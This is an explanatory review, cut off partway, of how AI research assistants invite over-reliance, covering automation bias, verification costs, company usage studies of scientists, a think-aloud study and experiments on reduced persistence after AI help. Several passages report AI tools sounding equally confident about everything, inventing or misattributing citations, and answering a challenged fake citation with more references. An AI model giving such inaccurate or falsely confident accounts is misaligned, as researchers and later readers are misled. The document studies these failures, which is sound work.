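# Human-in-the-loop design for AI research assistants: preventing over-reliance on generated ideas and literature summaries

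## What over-reliance on a research assistant is and how it is measured

An AI research assistant is software, built on a language model, that finds, summarises or compares scientific papers, or proposes research questions and plans. These assistants save researchers a great deal of reading, but they also make mistakes, and a researcher who accepts a misreported result may build months of work on it or repeat it in print. Human-in-the-loop design tries to prevent this by ensuring that a person can steer, check or reject the assistant's output before anyone uses it. Judging whether such a design works requires a definition of over-reliance and a way to measure it.

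### Kinds of assistant

A researcher studying whether afternoon naps help young children learn words could use four kinds of AI research assistant. A paper finder such as ResearchRabbit starts from a paper she already knows and finds others linked to it by citations or similar content. A summariser and question-answerer such as Elicit drafts answers from the papers to questions like how long the naps lasted in twenty trials. An idea generator such as the prototype IdeaSynth combines published findings into new research questions, such as whether naps also help bilingual children learn words. A deep-research agent searches many sources on its own and writes a long report with citations, such as a ten-page review of the research on naps and vocabulary.

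These tools differ in how much judgement they leave to the researcher. Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, describe a range from software that brings material to a scholar to software that makes some of the scholarly judgements itself. They put systems like AI Scientist at the far end. These systems review the literature, form hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results without a researcher in between.

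Mistakes are harder to recognise in generated ideas than in summaries. A reader can check a summary's sample size against the paper, but it may be unclear whether a proposed study is worth doing until somebody has done it. The definitions that follow therefore fit summaries well but ideas rather poorly.

### Reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts. Under-reliance means rejecting correct output, and its rate is the share of correct outputs that a person rejects. A person relies appropriately when they accept correct output and reject wrong output.

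All three terms describe behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) separates over-reliance from trust, which is a state of mind. One often occurs without the other. For example, our nap researcher may distrust her assistant and still paste its summary into a grant application the night before the deadline.

One explanation for this behavior is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without looking for evidence against it. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues serving as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion (a commission error) or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it (an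 omission error).

The 2017 experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both commission and omission errors. Correct advice from prescribing software cut participants' errors by 58.8%, while incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a faulty prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition without software. Omission errors need attention in literature work because the usual over-reliance rates don't count them. If a summary of nap research omits the one trial that found no effect, the reader has no wrong claim to accept or reject, so the reader's over-reliance rate stays at zero.

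Having a person in the loop does not by itself prevent over-reliance. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a conceptual analysis of human involvement in AI systems, considers someone who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without judging any of them. The process cannot run without this person, so there is formally a human in the loop, but nobody is overseeing the decisions. Frequent approval requests may produce this habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, most of which are probably for harmless commands.

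*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's July 2026 wording, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. This list is a sensible test for any assistant. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness will help much, because the bias is caused by the system's design and the workplace as well as by the overseer's own thinking.

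### Forty claims, four of them wrong

Suppose an assistant summarises a set of papers in 40 claims, 4 of which are wrong. A reader catches 1 of the wrong claims and rejects 2 correct ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right claims | 34 | 2 | 36 |
| Wrong claims | 3 | 1 | 4 |

She accepted 3 of the 4 incorrect claims, so her over-reliance is 75%. Her under-reliance is about 6%, because she rejected 2 of the 36 correct claims. Overall, she judged 35 of the 40 claims correctly, or 87.5%, while a colleague who accepts the whole summary without reading it scores 90%.

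Compared with accepting everything, each error caught adds one correct judgement and each right claim rejected removes one. Scrutiny therefore raises accuracy only if the errors caught outnumber the right claims rejected. With 4 wrong claims and 36 right ones, it can add at most 4 correct judgements but remove up to 36. A very suspicious reader who catches all 4 errors but also rejects 6 right claims scores 85%, the lowest score of the three.

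Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but in research they are rarely equally bad. Suppose a wrong claim left standing takes an hour to repair later, and a correct claim wrongly rejected takes five minutes to check against the source. Accepting everything then adds 240 minutes of work, our reader's judgements add 190, and the suspicious reader's add 30, which reverses their ranking by accuracy.

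Signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell two kinds of case apart, gives a cleaner description. It separates discrimination, the ability to tell right claims from wrong ones, from bias, the general inclination to accept claims. Let H be the share of right claims accepted (34/36), F the share of wrong claims accepted (3/4), and z the function that converts a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve. Discrimination is z(H) − z(F), here about 0.92. Bias is −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, here about −1.13, where a negative number means a leaning towards acceptance. Our reader has some ability to tell the claims apart, but she accepts most of what she sees. A warning that only makes her more suspicious would shift her bias, so she would reject more wrong claims but also more right ones. Better access to the sources could improve her discrimination.

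*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of scoring for workplace tests in which candidates check AI output, and treats over-reliance as too lenient a criterion for accepting that output. But in the advice-taking model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, while a neutral bias is best when the two are about equally accurate. Someone who wants only a high overall score should therefore mostly agree with a good assistant.

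Accuracy is a poor test of a person's ability when they can submit the AI's answer as their own. Peh and colleagues calculate how much information such a test question loses. If copying succeeds with probability c and a candidate succeeds with probability P, the question yields only a fraction 1 − c/P of the information about the candidate that it would yield if copying never worked. If copying succeeds 90% of the time and a skilled candidate succeeds 95% of the time, about 5% of the information remains.

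### When checking pays

Two papers offer explanations for why careful people accept wrong claims. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people seldom weigh each AI recommendation, and instead form a general rule about how competent the system is and apply it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) puts more weight on choice, suggesting that people compare the effort of checking with what they stand to gain from it, and over-rely when checking is not worth the effort.

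They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When the AI gave only a suggestion, participants over-relied on it more in medium mazes than in easy ones. When the AI also highlighted its path, over-reliance fell on the hardest mazes, where tracing the highlighted line saved the most work, but not measurably on the easier ones. Writing the same path as directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce over-reliance. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents did. In one condition with 15 participants, the display coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit.

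Over-reliance responds to effort and reward, at least in maze tasks. A maze has one right answer, and a wrong path visibly crosses a wall, but a false sentence in a literature summary looks like the true ones beside it, so the reader has to open a paper to check it. The time and effort a user needs to find out whether an output is right is called the verification cost.

One can turn the account into a rule of thumb. The formula and its numbers are an illustration; Vasconcelos and colleagues state their framework in words. Checking a claim pays when

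p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss if the error stays, and c the verification cost. Let a check take 3 minutes and find 80% of errors, and let an undetected error cost 60 minutes. If 10% of claims are wrong, a check saves 0.10 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average and is worth its 3. If 2% are wrong, it saves just under 1 minute and is not. The break-even point lies at an error rate of 6.25%.

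A more accurate assistant does not always make the final text more reliable. When the user diligently checks the 10% assistant's output, a fifth of the errors still slip through, so 2% of the claims in the final text are wrong. The 2% assistant with no checking also leaves 2% wrong, so it saves the user time without improving reliability. An assistant with a 6% error rate falls just below break-even, so the user stops checking and 6% of the final claims are wrong, three times as many as with the 10% assistant.

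L also depends on whose loss is counted. Coauthors, reviewers and later readers bear part of the loss from an error in a published review. If the researcher bears only 20 of the 60 minutes, checking saves her time on average only when more than 18.75% of claims are wrong. When the error rate is between 6.25% and 18.75%, she acts reasonably in skipping checks that would save time for the group as a whole.

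Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive a similar result from a full model of a worker and an employer. Their "verification surplus" is the chance of an AI error, times the chance of detecting it, times what the worker gains from redoing the task, minus the cost of checking. The gain accounts for the chance that the worker's own second attempt also fails. Because the employer has its own stakes in success and failure, a choice that is best for the worker can leave the employer worse off than before AI arrived, even without any psychological bias.

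Huang and colleagues also find that behaviour changes abruptly. Under the simple rule above, when 6.5% of claims are wrong, a reader whose checks find 80% of errors should check, and one whose checks find 75% should not. Although the two are almost equally skilled, the first leaves 1.3% of claims wrong, while the second, who doesn't check, leaves all 6.5%.

The illustration is too optimistic in holding d fixed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of human review in high-loss domains, notes that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so checks may become less effective as the assistant improves. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. The most promising term for a designer to change is probably c. At an error rate of 2%, checking becomes worthwhile again once it takes less than about 58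 seconds, and a link to the exact passage behind a claim could make it that fast. If Buçinca and colleagues are right about general rules, users may still skip even a quick check until something interrupts the habit.

### Errors, thinking and skill

Studies of over-reliance often conflate three outcomes that should be kept separate: how many errors the person catches, how much they think during the task, and how skilled they are afterwards without the assistant.

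The number of errors a person accepts and the amount of thought she puts in can move in different directions. The blue line in the maze experiment eliminated accepted errors in that condition but required hardly any thought. A reader may think hard about a summary and still miss every mistake in it because she lacks the background to spot them. A researcher whose assistant never erred could not, by definition, over-rely on it, but she might slowly lose the ability to read a methods section critically. Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool cognitive offloading. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure in a particular instance, from dependence, a long-run pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgement, and hold that either can occur without the other.

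The outcome that matters depends on the user. An experienced reviewer with a deadline may care only about errors, but a doctoral student's supervisor has reason to care about the student's skill even when every claim in the chapter is correct.

### The usual measures and what they miss

Researchers have no agreed measure of over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely appropriately on AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. Measuring only over-reliance can distort comparisons between designs, because an interface that makes people reject all advice will score well if a study counts only accepted errors. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, so they provide little direct evidence about scientists working in their own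 field.

The most direct way to measure how many errors people catch is to plant mistakes in the output and count how many of them people accept. The experimenter knows which claims are wrong, so both rates are easy to compute. But the rates are unreliable when there are few mistakes. In the 40-claim summary, catching one more would have lowered over-reliance from 75% to 50%. Planting more mistakes makes errors more common than they would be in a good assistant's output, and people may search harder when they keep finding errors. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than a model's own.

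Acceptance is also ambiguous because a person who accepts a right answer may have evaluated it or may already have held the same view. Ten of the studies in the review therefore ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. They then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice. This method suits tasks such as making a diagnosis or solving a maze, but someone who asks for a summary of papers she has not read has no initial answer to compare with the AI's.

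With free text, researchers often measure how much users edit the AI's draft, for instance by edit distance, which counts the changes between the draft and the final version. This measure cannot distinguish a reader who checked every claim and found nothing to correct from one who checked nothing. A user can also edit the style heavily and leave every false number in place. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also recording whether users open the cited sources. This is closer to measuring whether they check claims, though users can open a source without reading the relevant passage.

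Self-reports are easy to collect and explain motives well. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes. Those who do not check mentioned low stakes, lost time and trust that had grown with use, which is close to what the cost-benefit account predicts. The survey cannot show whether the checks find any errors. About 11% of the answers described checking when a result looks suspicious or contradicts prior knowledge, which will miss errors that look normal.

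Ratings of trust and effort have the same weakness, and they can also mislead. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company choosing an interface by user satisfaction would have picked a less effective design.

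Of these measures, only a later test without AI gives direct evidence of the skill a person retains. Peh and colleagues propose this approach for their workplace tests. It needs a comparison group that did the earlier work unaided, since people differ in ability to begin with. It does not measure the errors that went into the summary before the test.

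## How scientists use and check AI output: usage records and a think-aloud study

Experimenters can plant errors in AI output and count how many people accept them, but their participants are seldom scientists working on their own research. The companies that run AI tools have records of scientists using these tools in their own research, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published a study based on such records. These studies are good evidence of what scientists hand over to AI, but much weaker evidence of whether scientists catch its mistakes. A smaller study, in which 15 researchers talked through their work as they did it, gives a closer view of how researchers check AI output.

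### What scientists hand over

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million research messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The scientists worked in seven fields, including biology, physics and engineering, and had all enrolled in a programme that gives researchers free access. To protect their privacy, software sorted the messages by activity, such as reading, writing or data analysis, and the research team saw only the resulting categories. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages.

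According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. A scientist counted towards this figure after sending three messages about ideas during the study period. That threshold is low, since participants sent about 320 messages each on average, and three is less than 1% of that.

In about 36% of the messages about ideas, scientists asked ChatGPT to refine an idea they already had. In about 35% they gave it a specific question to help with, and in about 23% they asked it to propose research questions. The other 6% fit none of these categories. Liao and colleagues report that scientists often asked for proposals while exploring directions, but once they were developing a specific one, they usually supplied the question or idea themselves.

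When a scientist asks an AI for proposals instead of bringing her own idea, she has no earlier view to compare with its answer. She also asks at the point where the choice of direction affects everything that follows. The messages don't show whether she adopted any of the proposals, since she may have requested ten questions and discarded them all. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a news report on the study, Liao says it is still unknown how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers.

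Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Ideas and hypotheses featured in 4.2% of sessions with its chatbot Claude and 2.1% of those with Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). These figures are much lower than OpenAI's 68%, but they are shares of sessions, whereas OpenAI's figure is a share of people. A scientist who discusses ideas in 2 of her 50 sessions does so in 4% of them, and she would still meet OpenAI's threshold if those two sessions contained three messages.

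Anthropic estimates that researchers spend 7.1% of their working time on ideas and hypotheses, so they seem to use Claude for this less than for other work. Yet the 528 scientists in its survey, mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, ranked idea generation as the activity that matters most for research results. According to EconoTimes, the company suggests that some scientists may prefer to develop ideas themselves, or may think current AI is not very good at it. It also suggests that idea generation may be happening inside sessions that the software labelled as something else. Session labels cannot show which explanation is right. The first would mean that scientists are keeping an important judgement for themselves. If the second is right, a researcher might ask for a data analysis, receive a suggestion for the next experiment as well, and take it up without having asked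 for an idea.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by users of all kinds, not only scientists. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for users with more expertise in the subject. If scientists behave the same way, the most experienced ones may delegate the most work per instruction.

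### Follow-ups and time spent checking

Liao and colleagues also found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests on average. 智东西 reports that the rate was 38% for writing and communication, and 34% both for research software and for analysing evidence and theory.

Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when a request needed greater scientific expertise. Comparing within tasks helps rule out the possibility that demanding requests are concentrated in activities that attract more follow-ups anyway. The result could mean that scientists scrutinise answers to difficult requests more closely, or that ChatGPT gets those requests wrong more often and so gives scientists more to correct.

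The second explanation is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a scientist notices half of all wrong answers, whatever the difficulty, and follows up only on those. If 10% of answers to easy requests and 40% of answers to hard ones are wrong, she follows up on 5% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones, and accepts errors in another 5% and 20%. She follows up four times as often on hard requests, but she also accepts wrong answers four times as often, and her over-reliance rate is 50% for both.

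OpenAI's team also surveyed 251 participants. The most common difficulty, mentioned by 45.4%, was the time it takes to check and correct output, which is the verification effort discussed in the previous section. Many of these scientists therefore do some checking, but the survey doesn't show how much. If people skip checks that seem to take more effort than they are worth, then some of those who complain about the time are probably checking less because of it.

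Scientists in a Google study reported a similar burden. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) analyzed a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed more than 600 scientists. To find the scientific work in the sample, they removed non-work and educational interactions, kept the occupations where research is concentrated, and then applied a classifier for science. In the survey, scientists said that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also said that they spent substantial time verifying its output and had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

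Codreanu and colleagues attribute the backlog to AI speeding up some stages of research, such as computational work, more than others, such as physical experiments, so results pile up waiting for the slower stages. This limits how many generated ideas can be verified, because checking them requires experiments. A laboratory that can test only 5 of 50 hypotheses in a year must set the other 45 aside without evidence, based on how promising they look. The scientists in the survey also reported a shift towards safer questions. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant whom 许 quotes, has a related worry about the OpenAI results, which is that research may concentrate on the same popular topics.

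The time savings in both surveys are the scientists' own estimates. OpenAI's respondents thought they finished tasks almost twice as fast with AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such figures. He told Nature that people are poor judges of their own productivity, especially AI enthusiasts. Time spent checking may be particularly easy to underestimate because it comes in many short interruptions.

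More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study also used AI to evaluate manuscripts. Peer reviewers are among the last people who might catch an error that an author accepted from an AI tool. If they rely on a similar tool, they may well miss the same errors.

### What a chat log can show

Liao and colleagues cite the follow-up rate as evidence that scientists remain involved in the execution of research. But little can be inferred about over-reliance from that rate, because following up on about a third of requests is compatible with accepting almost any share of the wrong answers. Suppose scientists make 300 requests, get 30 wrong answers and follow up 100 times. Over-reliance could be zero if the follow-ups include all 30 wrong answers, or 100% if they all concern correct ones. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but finding it would require knowing which answers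 were wrong, and the categories only describe what scientists asked for.

Users send follow-ups for reasons other than checking the answer. Some want a revision, such as a shorter paragraph, which is probably one reason writing has the highest follow-up rate. Others who ask for clarification may already have accepted the answer and want to understand it better. Even when users explicitly ask for a check, the same system that produced the answer does the checking and may repeat its mistake.

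A conversation that ends with the AI's answer is just as hard to interpret. The scientist may have found the answer useless and closed the window, or pasted it straight into a manuscript. They may also have checked it by reading the cited papers, running the code on data with a known result, or asking a colleague. The log records none of these outside checks, which are likely to be more reliable than checks made within the conversation because they don't depend on the AI that made the claim.

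Rates per request are also hard to compare between people. If experts give an AI agent more work with each instruction, they have fewer requests to follow up on. An expert could follow up once on a day's work and a novice ten times on an hour's work, and the counts would make the novice look more careful.

The measurement has an unknown error. Critics in 许's report point out that nobody read the messages, so nobody could compare the software's labels with human judgement. If the software often mistakes a new request for a correction of the last one, the true follow-up rate is lower than a third. OpenAI could have estimated this error while keeping most of the privacy protection by asking volunteers to let researchers read a few hundred of their conversations.

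The participants were also self-selected, since they had applied to join the programme. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports more than 13,000 applications in the first wave and a lottery among eligible applicants for 10,000 places. The lottery makes those selected resemble the other eligible applicants, but they may still differ from scientists who never applied. It's hard to say which way this biases the results, because keen users may trust the tool too readily or may have learned from experience where it fails.

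Finally, the companies sell the tools they are studying. The OpenAI paper's three authors all have ties to the company, one as a paid contractor. The Google paper's three lead authors all work at Google or Google DeepMind, though several academics joined them. These ties are a reason to be cautious about favourable findings such as hours saved. The complaints about checking time are more credible, since neither company gains much by publishing them.

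In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let outside groups from Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit evaluator METR choose their own research questions and analyse roughly 250,000 Claude conversations each. A similar project on scientific work would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would still miss the checks that scientists make outside the chat.

### Fifteen researchers think aloud

Seeing those checks requires watching researchers at work. Gautam and colleagues did this with a think-aloud study, in which participants say what they are thinking as they do a task. Their 15 participants were mostly doctoral students, in fields from astrophysics to the history of industrial labour. Each worked on their own computer during a recorded video call of 60 to 90 minutes and completed a questionnaire before and after.

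The session had five parts:

1. Participants explored a research area with whichever AI tool they preferred, starting from one paper close to their own field.
2. In the paper finder ResearchRabbit, they picked out two to four possible research directions and outlined a literature review.
3. In the question-answerer Elicit, they took one of those directions further, found more papers and brainstormed research questions.
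4. They judged summaries or outlines that Elicit had generated, and improved them where necessary.
5. In an interview, they discussed how the tools might fit into their current projects.

The researchers then sorted the participants' remarks into themes and counted how many people raised each one. These counts measure how common a concern or habit was in the group, but not how many errors people caught, because the researchers neither planted errors nor counted real ones. People may also be more careful than usual when an observer is listening to them reason.

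### Why confident wording makes checking harder

Seven of the 15 participants objected that the tools sounded equally sure of everything. One, who had given up on AI tools after several poorly grounded answers, said, "No matter what question you ask, the platform always gives you an answer". A colleague who is unsure of a finding will usually hesitate or qualify it, so the listener knows to look it up. Participants had no such cue for which AI statements needed the most scrutiny.

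The previous section's rule of thumb shows why this matters. If each check takes 3 minutes, catches 80% of errors, and saves 60 minutes per error found, checking saves time overall when more than 6.25% of claims are wrong. Suppose a summary has 30 claims with a 1% chance of being wrong and 10 with a 16% chance. A reader who can tell the two groups apart checks only the 10 risky claims and saves about 47 minutes after subtracting the time spent checking. If all 40 claims sound alike, she knows only the average error rate, 4.75%. That is below the 6.25% threshold, so she reasonably checks nothing and misses the saving.

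A tool could therefore reduce over-reliance without becoming more accurate, by marking the claims most likely to be wrong. The marks would have to be reliable, because labelling the wrong 10 claims as risky would draw the reader's attention away from the errors.

Seven participants also described invented or misattributed material. Gautam and colleagues distinguish two forms. In one, the information is right but the tool credits it to the wrong source or to none. In the other, false statements appear among valid citations, which make the whole passage look sound. One participant described a third problem: "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection." This is slower to check than an invented paper, which a title search exposes in seconds, because it requires reading at least part of the cited paper.

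Nine participants were troubled by not knowing where the tools searched or how the tools selected papers. One said he could not work out how a tool chose the papers it added after a search. This lack of information makes omissions especially hard to catch. When a paper is missing from the results, the user cannot tell whether the tool filtered it out as irrelevant, failed to find it or had no access to the database that contains it.

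### The checking habits they devised

All 15 participants used what Gautam and colleagues call social credibility heuristics. They trusted a paper more if they knew the authors' earlier work, and otherwise looked at its methods, citation count, topic and place of publication. Researchers have long used these quick checks to judge papers, but the checks don't show whether the AI has described a paper accurately. If Elicit misreports a result from a famous laboratory, the laboratory's reputation makes the false claim more convincing.

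Eight participants checked authors' names, publication years and citations by hand, sometimes more than once. One preferred to read the abstract first to check that the tool had not invented something or taken it out of context, because she had seen that happen. These checks catch false references and gross distortions, but many smaller errors would survive because an abstract often omits the detail in question, such as how many participants dropped out of a trial.

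Others questioned the tool itself. One participant compared its claims with facts he already knew and asked it to explain its reasoning. The comparison tests at least the tool's general competence, but the explanation is weaker evidence because it comes from the same system and may be just as fluent when it's wrong. Another participant recalled telling ChatGPT that a citation it had given did not exist, and it responded with an apology and more references. In OpenAI's data this exchange would probably count as a follow-up, although the participant had already checked the citation outside the chat.

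Some participants wrote longer and more specific prompts to get more relevant answers. Three of them noted that this moved work from the tool to the user. Writing such prompts also takes knowledge of the field, so it is hardest for newcomers, who may need them most.

The last habit was to limit what the AI did. Ten participants kept it to organisational work, such as tracking decisions during a literature review or summarising large numbers of papers, and ten described restricting it to low-stakes tasks. Nine insisted on judging value, relevance and correctness themselves. This policy seems sound, but it depends on recognising which tasks are low-stakes. One participant's examples of background use were getting an overview of the literature and "finding a research gap". New studies start from such gaps, so if the overview leaves out a paper that already filled one, a researcher may make every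 later judgement herself and still spend a year repeating someone else's work.

Gautam and colleagues draw some conclusions that go further than their data. They write that participants consistently verified each AI output, but they counted manual verification in only 8 of the 15 participants. They also conclude that AI often adds to researchers' mental burden instead of reducing it. Participants described extra work, but they also said the tools helped them find and scan papers faster, and the study had no group working without AI to show which effect was larger.

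Most of these habits rely on knowledge participants already had, such as which authors are reliable, what a normal error bar looks like, and which facts a summary should contain. Many of the doctoral students began their studies before AI tools were widely available and learned to do research without them. One participant, an associate professor, worried that students would not be able to tell when a piece of information applied. Students who use these tools from the start will need the same knowledge to check the output, but may have fewer chances to learn it.

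## What AI help does to unaided thinking: the persistence experiments and related studies

If AI help weakens the knowledge that people use to check its output, or keeps them from acquiring it, they will get worse at catching its mistakes. Randomised trials have found that people do worse on a task shortly after AI help with it ends. The evidence on longer periods comes mostly from studies of doctors and is mixed.

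### Ten minutes with an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In the first trial, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant (GPT-5) for the first 12, while the control group had no help. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right result. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

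The AI group solved 57% of those last three problems, and the control group solved 74%. The AI group skipped 20%, compared with 11% in the control group. Pay did not depend on correct answers and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

This first comparison has a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. To remove people who could not do fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak participants probably stayed in the AI group. Removing the same share of the AI group would have excluded another 44 people. In the extreme case where all 44 had scored zero, the rest would have averaged about 75%, level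 with the control group, so the uneven exclusions could explain the whole gap.

In the second trial, with 667 people, the researchers tested everyone on three easy fraction problems before the assistant appeared, and based the exclusions on that test. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the last three problems, so that both groups lost something from the screen. Exclusion rates were now similar, at about 12% and 13%, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

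The third trial tested reading comprehension. Its 201 participants read pairs of short texts with conflicting views, for instance on whether esports are sports, and chose how one author would respond to the other. The AI group could use the assistant for five questions and then answered three alone.

The table shows results for the three unaided problems at the end of each trial. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups, measured in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

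| Trial | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | d | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

The drop in performance is fairly well established. It appeared in all three trials. In the second, it remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at people who had solved all three pretest problems (78% against 85%).

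The evidence that people give up more after AI help is weaker. In the second trial, which was the largest and had the fairest exclusions, the difference in skipping was not statistically significant. The difference was significant in the reading trial, but it comes from roughly 20 skipped questions in one group and two or three in the other. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast.

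It is also unclear whether the assistant damaged any ability that people already had. The control group spent the session practising fractions, and one of the final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to one they had already worked on. People who copied the assistant's answers missed this practice. Ten minutes of copying seems unlikely to make an adult forget how to multiply fractions, so missed practice probably explains most of the effect. A third group that spent the same ten minutes on something unrelated would help settle this. If that group scored as low as the AI group, the assistant would have prevented learning without harming existing skill.

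For a doctoral student who is still learning to judge papers, missed practice may be bad enough.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most of them, 61%, had mainly asked for answers, while 27% had asked for hints or clarification and 12% said they had not used it. Their unaided results differed considerably:

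| Use of the assistant | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and people who asked for answers did clearly worse. But participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start, and the result doesn't establish that an assistant should give hints. The pretest showed no significant differences between the groups, but it had only three easy problems, which measure skill roughly and motivation even less well.

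The people who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the problems, while the control group solved 77%. Neither group used AI, so the assistant can't have caused this difference. Most likely, people who turn down available answers are more able or more motivated than average. The same self-selection could explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

Better evidence would come from randomly assigning people to an assistant that gives hints or one that gives answers. Liu and colleagues cite a similar trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. The students later performed worse without help, but a version of the tutor designed to support learning reduced this harm without removing it. This supports the preference for hints, at least for school mathematics.

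### Why people might give up sooner

Liu and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One is a shift in how much effort people consider normal. After an assistant has solved several problems in seconds, two minutes of working by hand feels slow, though it would have felt ordinary before. Each use of the assistant could make unaided work feel harder and so make the next use more attractive.

The other mechanism concerns what people know about their own abilities. Someone who struggles with a problem and solves it learns that she can, which gives her a reason to persist with the next one. Someone who got the answer from an AI assistant lacks that experience, and may stop at the first difficulty because she underestimates her ability.

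Both ideas are plausible, but the trials tested neither. A researcher could test them by asking participants, just after the assistant disappears, how long the next problem should take and how likely they are to solve it. A simpler explanation for the skipping is that participants had just lost a tool that did the work for them, their pay did not depend on the result, and some may have been annoyed. The control group's disappearing sidebar only partly addresses this explanation, because it contained examples that group had already seen.

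The trials also do not measure how long the effect lasts, since the test followed immediately. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a study in which students trained at a game with AI help available on demand. The resulting performance gap remained weeks after training ended. Students told the researchers they knew too much help would hurt their learning but clicked for it anyway when a position was difficult. Awareness alone therefore did little to protect them, much as Laux and Ruschemeier suspect is the case with automation bias.

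### Losing "I don't know"

AI help can also change how people think while they are using it. A researcher who reads ten conflicting papers on naps should sometimes conclude that nobody knows yet. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that access to AI made participants far less likely to decline to answer.

In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions each about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of questions, while people who could ask an AI for advice declined 3%. Across the conditions without money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with AI.

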